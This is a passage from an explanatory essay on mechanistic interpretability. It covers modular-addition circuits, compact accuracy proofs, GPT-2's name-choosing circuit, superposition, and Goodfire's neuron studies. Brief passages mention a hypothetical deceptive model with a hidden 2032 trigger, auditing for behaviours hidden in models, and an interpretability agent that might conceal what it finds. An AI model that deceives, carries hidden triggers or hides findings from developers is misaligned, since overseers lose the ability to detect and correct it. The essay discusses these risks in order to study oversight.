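| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the hidden halos, which were denser. Between the two sets, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by 10%. Someone who expected new cases to resemble the training halos might still choose the network.

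The improvement is real, although it comes from one dataset and one kind of distribution shift. It is less clear that understanding produced it. A program found the formula, and the researchers could explain why heavy and close neighbours matter but not all of the formula's other features. The formula may have done better simply because it is short, which makes it less likely to fit quirks of its training data. If so, the result supports Rudin's case for replacing black boxes with simple models at least as much as it supports studying the internal parts of black boxes.

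The method also depends on designing the network so that its parts are easy to replace. Cranmer and colleagues tested it on simulated particles whose forces they knew. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the messages of an ordinary network had almost no relation to the true forces, scoring 0.03 where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the penalty raised the score to 1.00. For charged particles the penalty failed, scoring 0.004, and the researchers had to limit the length of the messages directly to reach 0.95.

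### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

An explanation can also help prove that a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks. But this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network, and each number added to the list would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

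The researchers shortened the proof by working out what the networks do. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much weight each part of the input gets in the output. In these networks, a number's weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 50 gets about 12 times the weight of 48. The networks then copy whatever has the most weight, which is usually the largest number.

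Because attention blends the contributions of the four numbers, the proof can skip most inputs. For example, if the network correctly answers 50 for the lists 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30, and in a few similar cases, it must also answer 50 for 12, 50, 7, 30. This is because a blend of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and each check helps to cover many other lists.

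This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every possible input. On average, it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation need about 2 million operations, but the best of the main versions guarantees just 70%.

The guarantee falls because the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival. If the unexplained part can change this gap by at most 3 points, the answer is guaranteed to be right. But if the proof can't rule out a change of 6 points, it has to count the answer as wrong, even if the network gets it right. These worst-case errors can also compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several connected parts of a network separately, the worst-case error was orders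 of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in practice, which would be a serious obstacle for larger networks.

Random testing would give a tighter bound on these networks' accuracy than the proof does. If a network failed on 3 of 3,000 random lists, a tester could say with 95% confidence that its accuracy was above 99.7%. The proof offers certainty, but a guarantee of 95.3% still allows failures on nearly 790,000 lists, so it wouldn't rule out a rare but serious failure. The proofs may be more useful for grading explanations of how a network works. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the explanation matched the network more closely, so a poor guarantee can be a sign that researchers have missed something.

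### The clock and the pizza

An explanation that is right for one network may be wrong for another that does the same job equally well. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A standard transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. A version whose attention gave every input the same fixed weight also placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it used a different method, which they call the pizza.

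The pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 11 + 5 all come to 4 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from the centre to 2. The midpoints of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, like cuts through a pizza, so the network can compute the sum from the midpoint's position.

This method has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, even though their sum is different. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor,

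score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is zero when a and b are opposite and small when they are nearly opposite. The network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

For single circles isolated in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the clock formula accounted for about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock formula could easily have taken the 75% figure and the neat circles as confirmation of the wrong explanation.

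Many networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since proposed one abstract algorithm for the whole task. Even if this description is correct, an engineer who wants to predict which sums a network is likely to get wrong still has to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza method.

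### Three explanations of the same task

Researchers can also disagree about networks with the same design and training. A well-known dispute concerns networks that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. Five cards can be reordered in 120 ways, and applying one permutation after another always has the same effect as some single permutation. The network receives two permutations and must output the one that combines them. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same task, training on 40% of the pairs and testing on the other 8,640.

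*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and then finds the shuffle that best fits the product. This would extend the clock method to other tasks, since a matrix can also represent a rotation. The evidence seemed strong, because two patterns predicted by the method accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the rest of the scores did no harm. The paper also reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and the products in its neurons.

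Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network stored or multiplied such matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. They proposed instead that neurons sort shuffles into groups according to where particular cards end up, which also fitted the rest of the evidence.

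In a simplified example, one neuron checks whether the card in slot 5 ends up in slot 1. The first shuffle moves this card to some slot, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on whether that is slot 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second shuffle moves a card from some slot into slot 1, and for that slot the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two numbers add up to zero only if the two slots are the same, in which case the card from slot 5 ends up in slot 1. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending slots, and together their results identify the combined shuffle.

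Stander and colleagues tested this by intervening in 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers, which should stop them from cancelling, reduced accuracy to 0%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs, which should make no difference.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found that these tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. They repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the second explanation couldn't fit, and got results in the same direction. They concluded that both earlier teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons work together. Their own explanation, which accounts for both the matrices and the groups, is that the matrices move a small set of points into one another's places.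 In one network trained on four cards, these points were the corners of a tetrahedron.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done. They trained 100 networks on the five-card task. The second explanation didn't give a useful guarantee for any network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for about half, and they say they understand only about half of the networks. A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may have overestimated the error from the parts left out. But all 100 networks, including the ones Wu and colleagues couldn't explain, had the properties that the earlier teams had described, so finding these properties isn't enough to show that someone understands a network.

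Stander and colleagues found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident in their conclusions, even though they had a small network, every possible input and a well-developed branch of mathematics to work with. The dispute is a good reason to distrust an explanation that only one team has tested. It is weaker evidence against interpretation itself, because the later teams found structure that the earlier ones had missed.

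### A circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and trained on ordinary text rather than on a task invented for an experiment. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it finishes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

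They traced the choice to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. The main heads work in three steps:

1. One group detects that "John" has appeared twice.
2. A second group uses this information to steer the last group away from "John".
3. The last group, called name movers, copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

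The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's contribution with the one it would have made to a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much this weakened the preference for "Mary". They then checked what the heads do, and found that when a name mover received a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

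Choosing between two names is easier than choosing the right word from the whole vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on the harder task, and the model got 79.7% right. The circuit mainly explains the choice between the two names, so it may not explain why the model sometimes prefers another word.

Wang and colleagues set three standards for their circuit. It should perform the task as well as the whole model, contain every part that the model uses for the task, and contain nothing irrelevant. The circuit did much better than a simpler comparison circuit, but it failed the hardest tests. The second standard, which they call completeness, is especially hard to meet because the model has backup heads. These don't normally copy the name, but they start to do so when researchers switch off the name movers. An experiment on the altered model can therefore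 mislead researchers about the original.

They also found attention heads that make the right answer less likely. They speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. They analyzed only the attention heads, not the layers of neurons between them. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on these layers, but they did not explain what the layers contribute, even for this one kind of sentence.

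## Whether results on small models carry over to large ones

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, roughly ten thousand times fewer than the largest models today, which have trillions. Researchers traced how it chooses between two names, but even for a model this small, their account was incomplete. Others have since studied the internals of much larger models, and they disagree about how encouraging the results are.

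### Five reasons for doubt

Researchers usually demonstrate interpretability methods on tasks that a precise algorithm can solve. For example, a network that adds two numbers and finds the remainder after division has to give exact answers, and it turned out to use formulas mathematicians already knew. There is no known formula for writing a tactful rejection letter, and a model that writes one well may rely on thousands of small patterns of phrasing, none of which matters much alone. Success with addition is therefore weak evidence that anyone could explain how a model writes such a letter.

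The work of studying a network also grows with its size. If a researcher spends ten minutes on each neuron, a network with 500 neurons takes about two working weeks, and one with 1.3 million takes more than a century. The number of connections grows even faster, because doubling the neurons quadruples the number of pairs.

An explanation of most of what a model does may leave out the rare behaviour that matters most. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers could explain everything it did before then and have no warning of the change. Hilton sees such cases as a reason to look inside models, since random sampling would almost never find them. But his team's experiments used transformers with only one to four layers.

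Someone who understands each part of a model may still not understand the whole. Suppose a model reaches an answer through a chain of 100 parts, and researchers read each part correctly 97% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that they have the whole chain right is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

To be right about the whole chain 95% of the time, they would have to read each part correctly about 99.95% of the time.

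The errors may not be independent, though. If a single faulty tool causes most of them, they will tend to occur together. In the extreme case, 3% of chains would contain all the errors and the other 97% would be entirely correct. Some errors may also be harmless because the network has backups, as GPT-2 small did. But errors may be most common in the chains behind unusual behaviour, because researchers have few examples to learn from, and those may be the chains they most need to get right. The calculation also leaves out mistakes about how the parts combine, which researchers could make even if they had read all 100 parts correctly.

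A large model may have no short description. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that this makes reverse-engineering a doubtful goal. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person could keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They reason that if such a short explanation existed, engineers could probably have made the model far smaller. They also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. Shortening an explanation means dropping exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that risks often arise in exceptional cases.

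This argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of an entire model, but a long explanation can still be useful if people can search it, as they do with an airliner's manuals. A single behaviour may also have a short explanation even if the whole model doesn't. Hinton's remark rules out a simple rule for recognising pedestrians directly from pixels, but a network might recognise them in many steps that people could describe one at a time. These replies are less helpful to a developer who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, because she would have to check all of a very long description.

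Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that researchers looking inside models start with patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of single molecules. One of their reasons is that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, which suggests that individual parts reveal less than their organisation. The steering vector that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the kind of tool they favour.

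### From Chinchilla to circuit tracing

An early test of these doubts came in 2023, when Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They found a small set of parts that seemed to produce the right letter in a multiple-choice question once the model had identified the right answer. According to AI Frontiers, the project took months of intensive work, and the parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

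That account comes from critics, but the researchers also called their explanation partial. The result supports the worry about effort more than the worry that nothing will carry over, because methods developed on small networks did find relevant parts in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. The result is also old, and researchers have since automated much of the work.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, replaces a model's neurons with a larger set of learned features that approximate them, then graphs how those features influenced one another on a single prompt. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

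*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the researchers' graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose those prompts and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours, whereas current models often write thousands of words while working on a task.

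In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the state-capital experiment in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They traced the model's own neurons instead of learned features, and they too found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Altering those neurons could change the answer.

They also studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They scored a circuit by holding every other neuron at its average activation and computing

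faithfulness = (circuit's preference − baseline) / (whole model's preference − baseline),

where the preference is how much higher the model scores the right form of the verb than the wrong one, and the baseline is the preference when every neuron is at its average. If the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the baseline is 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, holding the circuit at its average and leaving the rest of the model alone, in which case the preference should disappear.

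About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Earlier researchers had needed far larger circuits partly because they measured each layer's output, after the network had mixed its neurons' activations. Measuring the activations before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of scoring each neuron's influence then made them as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, without the errors that an autoencoder introduces.

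This is good evidence that individual neurons can be useful units in a fairly large model. But the sentences came from four templates, with 40 pairs of test sentences for each, and verb agreement is another task with a clear rule.

### Was superposition a mistake?

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought superposition made single neurons unreadable. The hypothesis rests on simple geometry. Two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

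feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's entry for that neuron, adds the products and sets a negative total to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features look half as strong as they are. If each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two are active together in about 0.03% of inputs. The network therefore gains a feature and makes few errors, but the first neuron now rises with feature 1 and falls with the other two, so its activation doesn't represent a single feature.

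Finding a neuron that responds to unrelated things doesn't prove superposition, since this can happen for other reasons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two neurons could store just two features at right angles to each other, with each feature at 45 degrees to both neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features.

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence, which he had helped to find. In 2019 he and Chris Olah were studying the image model InceptionV1 and saw a car feature that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.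 Another well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, he now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share.

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons, and Cammarata blames the network's design. When he trained a version with later improvements that help deep networks learn, keeping the network size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds. If superposition had made InceptionV1's neurons unreadable, the neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed the most unrelated things.

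This is a good experiment because the two hypotheses predict different results, but it depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. Not every image model fits his view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older network, the combinations of neurons along which activations varied most gave better explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's design too, but he also says that even the original InceptionV1 wasn't knotted.

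Language models might need superposition more because they have to store so many facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the information passing through the model. If the list mixed unrelated concepts, the neuron would add them all at once. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, two uses that had seemed unrelated.

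Facts also seemed to be spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts. This evidence has weakened the idea that networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily, but reading one neuron still usually won't reveal everything a model knows about something.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's most quoted figure comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. In current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs, which he calls poles, may have different functions. In preliminary audits, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

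The figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and treats it as the natural growth of a single job. Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop could reasonably count two or three jobs. People are good at finding links, so a fairer test would mix real pairs of a neuron's triggers with random pairs and see whether judges could tell them apart.

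The share of neurons that make sense also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's tool reported further unrelated jobs for this neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". A better tool would make this neuron look more coherent, but the same kind of fault could affect the readings of many neurons at once. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from small samples. Researchers have not necessarily described all of those neurons correctly.

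Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The change probably comes partly from better tools and newer models and partly from a different standard. Measuring how much each contributed would require applying the same standard to the old and new models.

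### Removing most of the activations

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, published more systematic measurements with his colleagues in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. This type of model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

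They first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. A language model's loss is the average of

ln(1 / probability it gave to the token that came next).

If the loss was 2.00 before, it would be 2.058 afterwards. If that increase were spread evenly across tokens, the model would give each correct token about 6% less probability. But if it were confined to one token in 100, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give each correct one about 1/330 of the probability it gave before. The average loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model has declined slightly overall or lost a rare ability.

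A small rise in loss can also represent a lot of training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring such damage by how much less computation would have produced an equally weak model. Suppose that, near a loss of 2.00, doubling the training computation lowers the loss by 0.04. A rise of 0.058, or 2.9%, then cancels almost one and a half doublings, leaving the model about as good as one trained with a little over a third of the computation. Nanda replied that the right conversion is usually hard to find, so this is only a rough guide to what a 2.9% rise might mean.

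The measurement also left out the model's shared expert, which is used for every token and whose activations the researchers didn't remove. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%. The model is still sparse by either measure, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

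### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does, and tested the descriptions in three ways. In one, a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. Random texts are easy to reject, even with a description that is too broad. If a neuron responds only to ski resorts in Colorado, the description "Colorado" would still do well, because most random texts have nothing to do with the state. Texts about Colorado's mining history would be a harder test, because they fit the description but wouldn't make the neuron fire.

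Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 passages out of 100,000, and the second model predicts correctly for 95% of the passages where the neuron fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The model would correctly predict firing in 95 passages and wrongly predict it in 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its predictions of firing would be right.

In the next test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations, token by token, with ones predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the loss that the best possible replacement could recover. For example, if switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could recover 0.008 of that, the predicted activations would recover about 0.006. This test is more demanding than detection because the strength of the activation matters, but it covers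 only cases where the neuron is strongly active.

The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because it shows that the descriptions can predict a neuron's response to new text, so a merely plausible description isn't enough to pass. It doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, though, because a neuron might fire very strongly for texts about Colorado and still have another function.

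Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have one function, or one that affects the output far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second function involving tornadoes. An engineer who ignored the rare function would usually be right about that neuron, but a developer looking for rare misbehaviour can't assume that rare functions are harmless.

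### More neurons in larger models

inneratom-ai repeated the test of sparsity on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary models, which use all their neurons for every token. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose:

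| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers support the worry about effort, even if most neurons are readable. If researchers understood 97% of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token, more than 8,000 would still be unexplained. Explaining a single choice can take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed 200 for verb agreement. The larger numbers are for preserving nearly everything the model does with a token.

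inneratom-ai also found a reason why neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look cleaner than they are. A component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons may seem selective because they see only certain kinds of token. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

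The choice of texts matters for all of these results. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning until the researchers tried a different collection of sentences. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for nonsense, for attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, or for prompts that contain a new pattern the model has to learn on the spot. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations like these. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

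### How other researchers replied

The October essay drew strong reactions before the November study came out. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he objected that it uses "readable" too loosely.

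Potts's criticism is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, although theirs come from a single model. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures probably measure different things, which would explain why they look contradictory. Someone can know that a neuron responds to Colorado without knowing how the model decides which holiday to recommend. If understanding means being able to explain such decisions from beginning to end, the figure could be very low even if most neurons have one main function. It is harder to say why it should be 0.01% rather than 1%, since there is no agreed way to measure understanding.

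Hilton criticizes how little researchers have achieved so far, but he doesn't dismiss the goal. *Returning to ARC* describes ARC's own plan as finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

Cammarata has also said that some people took his claims too far. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and treats the 90% as a rough estimate that he included because early readers wanted a number. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the news was not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The second point is a large concession, because the calculation about chains of 100 parts concerns what happens when parts combine.

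Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, because customers have more reason to pay for interpretability if they believe that neurons are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as a startup backed by Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists it among the outside organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's models. This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and anyone can check them because the Qwen models are open, as inneratom-ai's corrections show.

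### Could AI agents do the work?

Cammarata hopes that agents will run experiments on networks at a scale people never could. This looks realistic for describing neurons. inneratom-ai's figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.33 million neurons. If each takes an agent ten minutes, 1,000 agents could describe them all in just over nine days. Effort is therefore much less of a worry than it was when a team spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla.

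Combinations of neurons are harder to study. The same model has nearly 900 billion pairs, and at ten minutes a pair, a million agents would need about 17 years to study them all. They could skip most pairs, because most neurons hardly affect one another, but they would need a reliable way to decide which to skip. A pair that matters only in rare situations would be easy to miss.

Agents also need checking, and people can't read a million descriptions. Goodfire's tests partly solve this, because an agent that misdescribes a neuron will usually fail to predict when the neuron fires. No equally simple test shows whether agents have correctly explained why a model deceived someone, or noticed everything that should worry its developers. Agents from the same family as the model they are studying may share its blind spots, and a misaligned agent might conceal what it finds. Developers could have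 unrelated models repeat the work, and could plant known flaws for the agents to find. This would make the results more credible, but it wouldn't show that the agents had found all of the model's real flaws.

### What a small demonstration can justify

A demonstration on a small network can justify more research. Work on networks that add numbers showed that training can produce a mechanism people can recover, which nobody could have assumed beforehand. A funder can justify continuing if the research has a reasonable chance of success and a large enough potential benefit. The results on Llama and Qwen have raised that chance.

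To justify using a method on a large model, developers need evidence from that model, or one very like it, on the task they have in mind, but they don't need to understand the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons in open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. A developer could reasonably use neurons to look for problems she has no labelled examples of, and a trained classifier to catch known kinds of harmful text.

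The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now mostly aim for uses like these. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Developers therefore have a growing need to see inside models, though they may not be able to.

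A legal requirement needs much stronger evidence. If a law made companies explain a frontier model before releasing it, regulators would have to know what counts as an adequate explanation and have good reason to think companies could produce one. Neither results from a network that adds numbers nor descriptions of most of the neurons in a model with 35 billion weights can establish this. A company might comply by submitting a million accurate descriptions that reveal nothing about how the model would behave in a crisis. A narrower rule could be reasonable sooner. Regulators could require a particular internal test once trials on models of the same kind had shown that it catches dangerous flaws that behavioural tests miss, and had measured how often it raises false alarms.

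## Whether explanations help people trust the right outputs

Someone deciding whether to act on a model's output needs to trust it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. An explanation that raises trust equally in both cases does not make that trust better justified. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs over-reliance and rejecting right ones under-reliance. They can measure both by showing people a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations.

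### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate an explanation. At the most demanding level, experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a diagnostic aid. Ideally, researchers compare them with doctors who get explanations from another person. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different, which is close to what a rejected borrower needs to know. At the lowest level, researchers use no human participants and show that their method scores well on a measurable property, such as the number of rules in a list.

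The lowest level of evaluation only makes sense if someone has already shown that the property helps people, and researchers often skip that step. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a large database. Only 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those had tested a method on people, which is 0.7% of the total. The figure is rough because a keyword search misses some experiments and the total includes papers that had no method to test. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five, so by either count most claims rest on the lowest level.

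One reason is that experiments on people take time, money and ethical approval, and doctors or pilots are hard to recruit. Researchers may also think a short explanation in plain language is obviously clear. Even the 128 papers vary in quality. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

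In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a model they can read. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula that gave each feature a weight. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants could see the formula and others saw only its predictions, and the formula used either two features or eight. The predictions were the same across these versions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

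People who saw the two-feature formula predicted its output best. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box, even though the formula was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high, and people who could see how it worked corrected the price less than people who couldn't. If seeing this made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result.

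Being able to predict a model's output is therefore poor evidence that someone can catch its mistakes. This result is awkward for Rudin, because the two-feature formula is as readable as a model can be. However, the participants were lay people who spent a short time on a task that wasn't their job. The engineers who worked with Rudin on New York's electricity grid knew the subject and could change the model when they saw something wrong.

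### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

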